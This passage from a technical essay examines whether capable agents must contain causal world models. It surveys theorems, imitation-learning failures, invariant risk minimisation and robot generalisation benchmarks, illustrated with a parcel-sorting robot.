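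Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and let n be the greatest depth at which the agent is competent. Let δ now be the agent's failure rate, so that for every goal up to that depth, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that one can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

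For the reset button, with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.06 at a depth of 101 and 0.03 at a depth of 401. Even with a failure rate of 50%, the error at depth 101 would be at most 0.08. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the button breaks the belt once in 1,000 presses, the bound at depth 101 with a 10% failure rate is 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. An agent can therefore be very capable by this standard without encoding anything about an unusual accident.

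Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal about the very next state, its choices put no useful bound on any of the probabilities. For example, a robot that has to clear a jam with one press will choose the better of two buttons, whether they work 80% and 30% of the time or 2% and 1%.

The parcel robot's sorting task also ends as soon as the robot picks a belt, so the theorem about goals gives us no reason to expect the robot to have a model. The argument from switch points still applies, because it relies on varied interventions. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For example, if a state includes both a parcel's supplier and its weight, a robot can plan perfectly by knowing how whole states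 follow one another, without knowing whether the supplier affects the weight or the reverse.

One experiment used agents trained in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The probabilities could still be recovered with a low average error, which fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals. This is encouraging because real agents also tend to be good at most things and fail completely at a few, though the simulated environment was very small.

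Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much one can learn about an environment from an agent's success at a single goal. They assume that the environment has n states and m actions, and that every possible set of probabilities is equally likely at the start. They prove that learning which policy is best for one reward then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. There are mⁿ possible policies, and each is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, so finding out which is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

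For an environment with two actions and 126 states, the same number as the entries in the table robot's table, this comes to 126 bits, or one bit per state. A full description of the environment would need 31,500 separate probabilities. So even perfect success at one goal is compatible with a vast number of environments.

### Average success and incomplete information

It is more realistic to assume that an agent does well on average than that it never does badly. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that bet on whether a certain result will follow a certain series of actions. Suppose the result has probability ½ + m or ½ − m, and that the agent chooses the worse side of the bet with probability w. The proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible is

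w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the result is 95% likely, m is 0.45, and a shortfall of 2% means the agent picks the wrong side about 2% of the time. If the result is 51% likely, the same shortfall allows it to pick the wrong side about half the time. Good average performance therefore requires an agent to get most of the clear cases right, but we can infer very little from it about how the agent handles the close ones.

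Nayebi uses such bets to recover approximate probabilities for what happens after each action. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, these are probabilities of the form P(next state | do(action)). But Nayebi proves that these probabilities don't in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, even if the agent is perfect.

Suppose two depots each have a robot with a left and a right reset button, and each button clears a jam half the time. In the first depot, half the jams respond to either button and the rest respond to neither. In the second, exactly one button works on each jam, and which one it is varies at random. If a robot clears a jam with the left button, would the right button have worked too? It would have in the first depot but not in the second. The best policies are the same in both depots, so success can't show which answer an agent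 would give. The same problem arose in the case of Ted's lung cancer.

Nayebi's results also cover agents that can't observe everything relevant. For these agents, simple bets aren't enough to recover the probabilities. If 70% of the sealed boxes in one depot are heavy and 90% in another, the best bet is "heavy" in both. But we can offer the robot a choice between betting on "heavy" and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. It prefers the lottery once that chance exceeds 70% in the first depot and 90% in the second. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give each probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

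An agent that can't observe everything also needs a memory. Suppose a mechanic replaced the weak belt's motor yesterday and the robot has no gauge. The right belt for a 13 kg parcel now depends on that replacement, which the robot can no longer see. If its memory is the same whether or not the replacement happened, it must do badly in one case.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about many goals in a similar direction and proves it with a much smaller set of goals. For agents that choose partly at random, the extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half. The reset button example shows why. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", and did everything else perfectly, would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but its choices would contain no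 information about how often the button works.

### Telling the agent what has changed

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly which intervention has taken place. Real robots rarely get this information. If a supplier changes its boxes without warning, for example, the robot has to notice the change itself. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting without being told is strictly harder. An agent that can do this could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem would apply to it too.

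The reply is valid, but it helps less than it seems to. In the proof, the agent must decide with its inputs switched off. A robot that sees nothing and isn't told about the change has to make the same decision every time, and the theorem assumes that no single decision is always best. So no agent could meet the requirement then without being told. The reply is more convincing for an agent that infers the change from evidence, for instance by trying a few parcels first. Richens and Everitt allow for this, provided the resulting policy still has low regret.

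### A model in the behaviour or in the agent?

A more serious objection is that these theorems are about what agents do, while a claim that an agent has a model seems to be about what is inside it. We could add an entry for every intervention to the table where the robot looks up its choices. With enough entries, its regret would be as low as we liked, and we could reconstruct a causal model from its choices, even though the robot would still have only its table.

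Richens and colleagues accept this point. They say they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but they make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about the form the information takes. In terms of our four meanings of "understands", these theorems support the claim that an agent's choices carry the information in a causal model, but they don't establish that the agent holds such a model and uses it to choose.

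One could reply that the table would have to be impossibly large. A variable with two values has four local interventions, if we include leaving it alone, so ten such variables give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Mixtures add infinitely many more. Any robot of reasonable size would have to calculate its answers, and a causal model is an efficient way to do that. I think this makes an internal model more likely, but this argument is about which designs are plausible and doesn't follow from the theorems.

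One might also suspect that the model exists only in the mind of the person who reconstructs it. This is a fair worry about some older theorems. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it acts as if it had particular beliefs and were pursuing a particular goal. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a goal even to an agent that acts purely at random, which wouldn't show that it had learned anything. Their own method recovers the true probabilities of the environment, and an agent couldn't succeed at so many goals if its choices didn't depend on those probabilities in the right way.

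The method can also miss a causal model that the agent has. A robot that predicts jams perfectly but plans badly will make poor choices, and a model reconstructed from those choices will be poor too. High regret is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent, even though low regret is good evidence that it's present.

### Whose model is it?

The evaluator chooses the variables before asking any questions, and the reconstructed model is expressed in those variables. For the same robot, questions about kilograms and motor limits produce a more detailed model than questions about "heavy" and "light" parcels. So we can't infer the robot's own variables from the reconstructed model. They might be load fractions or something we have no word for.

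Like any difference in variables, this one is harmless as long as the robot's variables and ours keep matching under the relevant interventions. But if we, as evaluators, left out a common cause of two variables, the theorem's assumptions would no longer hold, and we might reconstruct a causal link that doesn't exist.

### No real agent is this robust

The weight rule from the first section scores 95% however we paint the boxes, but it falls far short of the performance that Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes. Suppose the weight sensor sticks at "light" and we tell the robot so. The best response is to sort by colour, which would still score 95%. The weight rule sends everything to the weak belt and scores 50%. The theorem requires near-perfect decisions after this change, every other change to every variable, and every mixture of such changes. No finite series of tests could establish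 that an agent meets this standard.

Richens and Everitt acknowledge that the set of interventions is large, and they expect an agent that is robust to fewer of them to still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. That seems right. In the parcel example, if a robot makes the best decisions only when we intervene on the supplier or the weight, we can still recover how the weight depends on the supplier, but not how the supplier depends on the shift. The results for average performance also help, but they apply only to the kinds of bets or goals on which someone has measured the average.

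The theorems may be more useful for showing that an agent isn't robust than for showing that it has a causal model. If an agent's choices don't carry the information in a causal model, there must be some intervention under which it does badly, even if nobody has found it yet. For the colour rule, repainting the boxes is such an intervention. As Richens and Everitt note, an agent also can't become this robust if its training data don't determine the causal model.

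## Can an agent learn causes by watching alone?

Many robots learn by copying recordings of people at work, and language models get most of their knowledge by predicting text. During this training, they don't change things to see what happens. They may still acquire correct causal knowledge, depending on what the data contain and what the learner can assume about how the data came about.

### What records leave open

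*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that for almost every causal model, the facts at one of Pearl's three levels leave some questions at higher levels open. "Almost every" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

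The known exceptions concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, experiments are enough to answer every what-if question about the two. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions, because whenever recorded variables are related, one unmeasured factor could be determining all of them. In the parcel depot, this factor would select each parcel's supplier, colour and weight in exactly the recorded proportions. The records would look the same, but assigning a parcel to supplier A would not make it heavier.

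More records of the same kind or more computing power can't supply the missing causal information. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much is missing in one family of causal models. Even with unlimited observational data, the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables, while a description of all the associations can stay the same length. That family is a worst case, but it shows how a learner could predict perfectly and still know very little about interventions.

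Bareinboim and colleagues don't conclude that causal learning from records is impossible, because some assumptions can fill the gap. One is a causal diagram, which specifies which variables may directly affect which. Suppose each supplier uses its usual colour for 90% of its parcels and the other colour for the rest, whatever the weight. Then 86% of brown boxes are heavy. If we know that the supplier is the only common cause of colour and weight, and that colour doesn't affect weight by any other route, we can work out what repainting would do:

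P(heavy | do(brown)) = P(heavy | brown, A) P(A) + P(heavy | brown, B) P(B) = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5.

So the records contain the answer, but we need the diagram to extract it. We also need the exceptions, because if B never used brown boxes, there would be no records of B's parcels in brown boxes and we couldn't fill in the formula.

Another useful assumption is *faithfulness*, which means that variables are unrelated in the data only when the causal structure makes them so, never because two effects happen to cancel. If a parcel's weight is unrelated to the motor's limit overall, but related to it among parcels that jammed, we can conclude, given faithfulness, that jams don't cause the weight or the limit. A learner can often discover part of a causal diagram this way from records alone.

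### When more information makes an imitator worse

The simplest way to copy an expert is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes one way this can fail. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to predict braking from the pedestrians on the road, and it drives better.

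The parcel robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose parcels arrive on pallets of 20, with each pallet all heavy or all light at random, and a person always picks the correct belt. The person's choice matches the previous one for 97.5% of parcels, because it can change only between pallets and does so half the time. If the robot can see which belt the last parcel took, the rule "use the same belt again" predicts the person's choice better than the weight sensor, which is correct 95% of the time. But when the robot works alone, following this rule will make it repeat its own first choice forever and sort only about half the parcels correctly.

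de Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot, and the video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition the policy could also see the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. In the other condition it couldn't. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. With the extra information, policies needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra information was *better* at predicting the expert on new demonstrations and worse at playing.

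They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, where nobody had added a misleading symbol. Policies given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies without this history, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when they drove, they went just over half as far and had about 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, but the difference in distance suggests that better prediction of the expert doesn't always mean better driving.

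Their remedy starts by training one network to imitate the expert under every possible assumption about which inputs matter, showing it a random subset of the inputs each time. With the 30 inputs they used for Pong, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, subsets. They then let the network act with different subsets and record its total score. To avoid trying them all, they estimate how much each input adds to the score and favour subsets that contain the useful ones. This is a *targeted intervention*, in which they run the policy to test which of several causal hypotheses is right.

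On the hill and hopping tasks, this method found the true causes and, after tens of attempts, performed almost as well as policies without the extra input. A rival method that compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's needed about 1,500 attempts on the hopping task. In another version, de Haan and colleagues asked the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed tens of thousands of questions for the hopping task. But asking the expert didn't work for the video games.

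Researchers also tried to find the causes from the demonstrations alone. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the two real causes of the expert's action, the car's position and speed, shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it. The previous action, which was irrelevant, shared 0.65 bits. A standard test measures how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. The three inputs added 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the test would have rejected them all. The car's position and speed follow exactly from its previous state and action, so they add nothing even though the expert relies on them. This violates the faithfulness assumption, and this kind of exact dependence on the past is common in robot tasks.

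An intervention can be less demanding than these. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the state in which each demonstration starts, without asking the expert questions or using a score. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

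The original experiments warrant caution because, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out, de Haan and colleagues demonstrated their remedy in simplified environments with a deliberately added distraction. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some researchers also blame *covariate shift*, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the demonstrations. Both descriptions seem right in the pallet example, since the robot follows the wrong cue and this matters only once it produces the cue itself. The 2026 paper adds that most fixes address one version of the problem, and nobody has shown that they transfer to another. Consulting the expert during practice is more general but takes a lot of effort.

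### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An imitator can also fail when the expert knew something that the imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

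When the model chooses without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it, but the location did not cause the model's choice. In Pearl's notation, P(prize | box 1) is 1 and P(prize | do(box 1)) is 0.5. An agent should use the second probability for its own actions. It can learn from the effects of those actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

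Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If we see the expert pull arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is best rather than arm 1 go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or 6. If arm 3 then pays nothing, they go down by a factor of 0.75/0.25, or 3. A learner that pulls arm 3 itself, loses, and applies both factors will double its odds on arm 3.

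In one of three runs, such a learner pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and was rewarded only 5 times, although arm 1 was the best. In another, it settled on arm 2. When the learner treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the problem, but the calculation shows why it occurs.

The same problem can affect a language model, because it predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot guessing that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, but the chatbot later repeats the guess, partly because its own statement looks like evidence from someone who knew the menu. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues more generally that a model that predicts an expert usually doesn't make an equally capable agent.

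To fix this during training, one can let the agent act and then have the expert reveal the right action. Training teaches the agent to predict the expert's action, while the agent's own action stays in its history. The agent then learns that its past actions carry no information about the hidden facts. This requires an expert who knows those facts and is available during training. With recordings alone, the agent may choose an action that the expert didn't take, and the recording can't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Even a recording of every possible sequence wouldn't solve it without assumptions about what the expert knew.

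The problem disappears if the agent can see everything that influenced the expert, and it is small if the agent's observations soon reveal the missing facts. Suppose the person in the parcel robot's recordings knew which motor was installed. If the robot puts a 13 kg parcel on the weak belt, it should wait to see whether the belt jams before concluding anything about the motor.

### Comparing environments

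Engineers usually mix data from different sources before training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that this destroys useful information, because relationships that differ between sources are unlikely to be causal ones we can rely on. Suppose two depots have a poor weight sensor, and the suppliers are less consistent about colour in one depot than in the other:

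| | Depot 1 | Depot 2 | New depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches weight | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Sensor matches weight | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If we pool the data from depots 1 and 2, colour is right 85% of the time and the sensor only 75%, so a learner will prefer colour. If we keep the depots separate, the learner can see that colour's reliability changes and the sensor's doesn't. If it then relies on the sensor, it will score 75% in the new depot instead of 10%. The learner is still only watching, but it now knows which depot each parcel came from. It must also assume that a relationship that is stable across these depots will be stable elsewhere.

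*Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters and colleagues published in 2016, applies this idea to a list of measured variables. It assumes that the environments differ through interventions that leave the mechanism producing the target unchanged. It then looks for a set of variables that predicts the target with the same pattern of errors everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

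Y = X₁ + noise
X₂ = Y + other noise

The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the other noise always has variance 1. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both environments. For predicting Y from X₂, it is 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other, so the relationship with the effect gives itself away by changing. (Strictly, the 2016 method would fail here, because the size of the errors in Y also changes.)

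The number of sets the method has to compare also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and it needs meaningful variables to start from, whereas a camera provides only pixels. *Invariant risk minimisation* is therefore meant to learn suitable variables from the raw input. It searches for a representation Φ such that the same predictor, applied to Φ, is optimal in every environment. For common measures of error, this means that the average of Y for any given value of Φ is the same in every environment.

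Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, with the same percentages as in the table above. The digit's colour corresponds to our box colour, and its shape to our sensor. Ordinary training scored 87% in the training environments and 17% in the new one. Invariant risk minimisation scored 71% in the training environments and 67% in the new one, close to the 73% scored there by a network that couldn't see colour.

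The full method is too hard to compute, so they used a simpler version. It minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where Φ now stands for the whole predictor, Rₑ is its average error in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 wouldn't reduce the error in any environment.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a simple case in which this isn't enough. In parcel terms, suppose the sensor is right 90% of the time, colour matches weight 80% of the time in one depot and 75% in the other, and in a new depot it matches only 10% of the time. Let "heavy" be 1 and "light" be −1. The average errors are:

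| | Depot 1 | Depot 2 | New depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariant method | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simpler version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simpler version does worse in the new depot than ordinary training. When sensor and colour both indicate "heavy", it predicts 0.956, but the true average in depot 1 is 0.946. When only the sensor indicates "heavy", the prediction is 0.294 and the true average is 0.385. One prediction is too high and the other too low, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't help, and the penalty is zero. All three predictors would lead to the same choice of belts in this example, so the damage is only to their confidence.

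*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear setting, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than unstable features. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the right one. In a nonlinear setting, some predictors are almost indistinguishable from the right one on the training data but behave like ordinarily trained predictors in environments that are different enough. If the unstable relationships reverse, these predictors are wrong nearly every time.

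Practical results were also disappointing. Kamath and colleagues cite a comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, in which ordinary training with modern networks and varied training images did as well as any method designed to handle new environments.

A stable relationship may also be hard to find because the useful feature is an effect of the target, as a sensor reading is an effect of a parcel's weight. If half the parcels in a depot are heavy and the sensor is right 75% of the time, a reading of "heavy" is correct 75% of the time. In a depot where 90% of parcels are heavy, the same reading is correct 96% of the time. A learner looking for a stable relationship between readings and weights might therefore reject the sensor, although it works the same way in both depots.

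Another proposal was to identify causes by how quickly a model adapts to a new environment. If X causes Y and someone changes the distribution of X, a model that predicts X and then Y from X needs to change only its first part, while a model that predicts Y and then X from Y has to change both. If each variable has 20 possible values, the first model adjusts 20 numbers and the second adjusts 420. But *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) found that the model with the wrong direction can adapt faster when someone intervenes on Y. Adaptation speed is therefore a reliable sign of causal direction only if we already know something about where the change occurred.

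### Reciting causal facts and learning to experiment

Text differs from the depot's records because people write down what they have learned from experiments. A model can read that smoking causes cancer without working it out from medical data. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models are reciting such facts when they answer causal questions correctly. The words "smoking", "causes" and "cancer" are only correlated in text, but the correlation matches a causal relationship in the world because the writers knew about it. On this view, correct answers are no evidence that the model could discover a causal relationship itself.

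Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents to imitate an expert who experimented on a system to find out how it worked and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. When allowed to act afterwards, they experimented on new systems, discovered causal links that were absent from their training data, and used them. Language models trained only to predict text could do something similar after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations.

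This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The agents learned passively, but their training data contained the results of the expert's interventions, and they gathered more interventional data when they acted. "Learning by watching" can mean watching a system run by itself or watching someone experiment on it, and the theorem rules out much less in the second case. The problem that Ortega and colleagues describe also need not arise if the expert chose each experiment using only information that the learner had too.

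Both papers can be right, because knowing a causal fact is different from knowing how to find one. Suppose a language model reads thousands of repair reports. From the sentence "worn motors jam at lower weights", it can learn to answer questions about motors correctly. From reports in which mechanics changed one part at a time, it might also learn to use that method on a machine that no report describes. Asking it about motors wouldn't show whether it has learned the method. A better test would give it an unfamiliar machine with meaningless labels, let it choose what to change, and then ask it to predict the effect of a change it hasn't tried. Neither paper's argument depends on how well the models of 2023 performed.

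### Demonstrations with random actions

If interventions in the training data are so useful, one might ask demonstrators to include some. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, did this in three simulated tasks in which several agents have to coordinate, for example by opening two doors in the right order. Expert agents act on intentions that the learner can't see, so the learner may confuse the effects of an action with whatever usually accompanies the intention behind it. Ghosh and colleagues replaced each expert's usual policy with a mixture:

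(1 − σ) × expert's policy + σ × random action.

With σ = 0, the learner sees only expert behaviour. If σ is raised to 0.1, 10% of an agent's actions are random, so no hidden intention explains those actions.

As σ increased, the learned causal diagrams became more accurate in all three tasks. The world models also made better predictions when agents behaved very differently from the experts, with error falling by up to a hundredfold on a navigation task. Adding more demonstrations without increasing σ made little difference, as expected if the problem is the kind of data rather than the amount.

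Across 1,240 trained models, those with better causal diagrams also predicted better, but this was because both improved with σ. Among models trained with the same σ, the two were not correlated. When the agents could see everything, a world model with no explicit diagram did as well as one that used the discovered diagram. The diagram helped when agents could see only part of the scene or when the layout changed, and an incorrect diagram was worse than none. So an agent may be able to predict the effects of interventions well without a built-in causal diagram, if its data contain enough interventions.

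Too much randomness made some models worse at adapting to new layouts. The number of demonstrations required by Ghosh and colleagues' error bound also grows in proportion to 1/σⁿ for n agents, so with σ = 0.1, each additional agent multiplies that number by ten.

If a person always chooses the right belt, the recordings contain no heavy parcels on the weak belt, so the robot can't learn from them what happens when one is put there. In a real depot, random actions would provide that information by causing jams. With σ = 0.1, about 25 of every 1,000 parcels would be heavy ones sent to the weak belt at random, and each would cause a jam. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety system.

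## What do generalisation tests for robots show?

Many of the robots that researchers now test run on a *vision-language-action policy*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, add a part that generates movements (the *action expert*), and train the combination on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, which is a form of behavioural cloning. Each recording has a single instruction, such as "put the red apple in the basket", for all its images and movements. A widely used example of such a policy is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In one typical setup, it plans 16 movements at a time, which cover about a second.

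To test generalisation, researchers change something and count how often the robot still succeeds. The usual changes differ a lot in what they can reveal about causal understanding:

| Change | Variable changed | Does the right action change? | Typical range | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Appearance of the whole scene | No | Brightness, direction, colour, shadows | Image |
| Background | Surfaces around the objects | No | New textures and materials | Image |
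| Camera | Viewpoint | No, but the same action now goes with a different image | Shifted or turned camera, wider or narrower view | Geometry of the view |
| Object position | Where the target is | Yes, the robot must reach elsewhere | Target moved, or two objects swapped | Objects |
| New object | What the robot must handle | Often, because the grasp differs | New colours, shapes and sizes | Objects |
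| Reworded instruction | Wording | No | Paraphrases, longer sentences | Words |
| Changed instruction | The requested object or operation | Yes | Another object or verb in the same scene | Goals |
| Changed physics | Mass, friction, centre of mass | Only if the old movement would now fail | 8 to 25 times the mass in one study | Forces |

A policy that copes with new lighting and backgrounds may still have no information about why objects slip, tip or fall, because it doesn't need that information to pass those tests. Only the rows where the right action changes contain interventions that test causal understanding. Even then, a robot that reaches correctly for a moved mug has shown that it learned something about positions, but the test doesn't show whether it learned anything about weight.

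### The main benchmarks

Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks and 50 demonstrations of each. Training and testing use the same tasks, objects and style of instruction, so a high score, such as π0.5's 96.9%, shows little beyond competence at the training tasks.

LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues released in 2025, has 10,030 variants of these tasks. They change the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. The success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with a changed camera and 6.6% with a new starting pose, but only to 78.5% with new backgrounds. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a changed camera, 37.2% with a new starting pose and 92.4% with new backgrounds.

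Scores have risen quickly since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, 2.1 points more than π0.5, and 96.2% with new starting poses. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects are still a problem. Scores from different teams aren't directly comparable, though. *CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.1% for a modified π0.5 trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations.

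Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that none of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus alters the task itself. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) lists five kinds of change in another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, which does alter the task: changes to the object's attributes, its position, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Xu and colleagues used two of these, swapping the positions of objects and naming a different object in the same scene. Replaying a movement from training fails in both cases. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded about 21% of the time with swapped objects and less than 1% of the time with a new target. π0.5 therefore scores about 97% on LIBERO, 86% on LIBERO-Plus and 11% on these two tests. Someone who saw only the first two figures could easily conclude that it follows instructions.

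In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the scene while the robot was already reaching for something. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice, with identical movements up to that moment, and made the change in only one run, so differences in the robot's earlier movements can't explain the result. The changes lowered the success rates of all 14 policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target or its destination lowered them by 21 to 52 points, while changes to appearance or clutter lowered them by 1 to 16. SmolVLA, a small policy, had the smallest overall drop, but only because it rarely succeeded even without a change. When the scene changed, it failed in more than half of the cases it could otherwise solve.

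Five of the 14 were *world-action models*, which learn to predict how the scene will develop as well as what to do. They weren't consistently better or worse than the others. Letting policies observe the scene more often didn't remove the losses either.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checked five benchmarks for four weaknesses: tasks that a robot can solve with a shortcut, score differences that aren't statistically significant, gradual overfitting to the test, and dependence on the source of the data. LIBERO and CALVIN failed several of the checks. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 failed fewer, but researchers cite them much less often as evidence of progress.

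### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

Xu and colleagues explain why a policy might learn to ignore its instructions. Let a be the movement, v the image and ℓ the instruction. H(a | v) is the uncertainty about the movement that remains after seeing the image, and H(a | v, ℓ) is what remains after also reading the instruction. These are the lowest training losses that a policy can reach without and with the instruction. They satisfy

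H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

because the instruction can't add more information about the movement than it adds to the image in total. If the scene nearly always reveals the task, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, and a policy that never reads the instruction can do almost as well in training as one that does.

Suppose each parcel comes with a manager's note, either "strong belt" or "weak belt". Half the parcels are brown and half are white. The note is "strong belt" for 99% of the brown parcels and "weak belt" for 99% of the white ones. A robot that reads the notes can reach a loss of zero. A robot that looks only at colour can reach 0.08 bits per parcel, compared with 1 bit if the notes had nothing to do with colour, so reading the notes would lower its loss only slightly. But if the manager later reverses every note, the colour robot will choose the wrong belt 99% of the time.

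The inequality shows that a policy loses little by taking this shortcut, but not that training will find it. Xu and colleagues argue that the policy that ignores language is simpler, so gradient descent, the usual training method, favours it. That is plausible, but the camera experiments below show that the choice of network also matters.

To fix this, they first train the action expert on images and movements with the words hidden, then add the words and train the whole policy. They reason that by the second stage, only the words can reduce the loss further. This isn't fully convincing, because the same inequality limits that further reduction to H(ℓ | v), so the incentive to use the words is as small as before. The experimental evidence is more convincing. In a simulated pick-and-place test with random layouts, the same network succeeded with unfamiliar objects 84% of the time with the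 extra stage and 56% without it. On the LIBERO-PRO tests with a new target, the full method succeeded only 28% of the time on average, though that was a large improvement on π0.5.

### Swapping the camera against the task

The most informative experiments of 2026 built a correlation into the training data on purpose and then broke it. Gerigk and colleagues repeated Xing and colleagues' camera test, which swaps the camera positions of two LIBERO tasks after training, on a wider range of policies. They also recorded how often the robot went for the bowl that belonged to the other task. These are the results for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs:

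| | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, original pairing | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Success, swapped | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Wrong task, swapped | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Success, swapped, with remedy | 48% | 28% | 73% |
| Wrong task, swapped, with remedy | 0% | 28% | 0% |

π0 and π0.5 almost always carried out the task that went with the camera view. SmolVLA also did badly after the swap, but it never went for the wrong bowl, so its failures need another explanation. Perhaps it had trouble judging distances from an unfamiliar view. A benchmark that recorded only success would show 0% and 10%, and we might wrongly conclude that all three policies had the same fault.

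Other researchers have also tried to separate these kinds of failure. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) gives a policy separate scores for how well it moves and whether it follows the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaces the noun in the instruction, or the whole sentence, while keeping the scene and the robot's starting state fixed.

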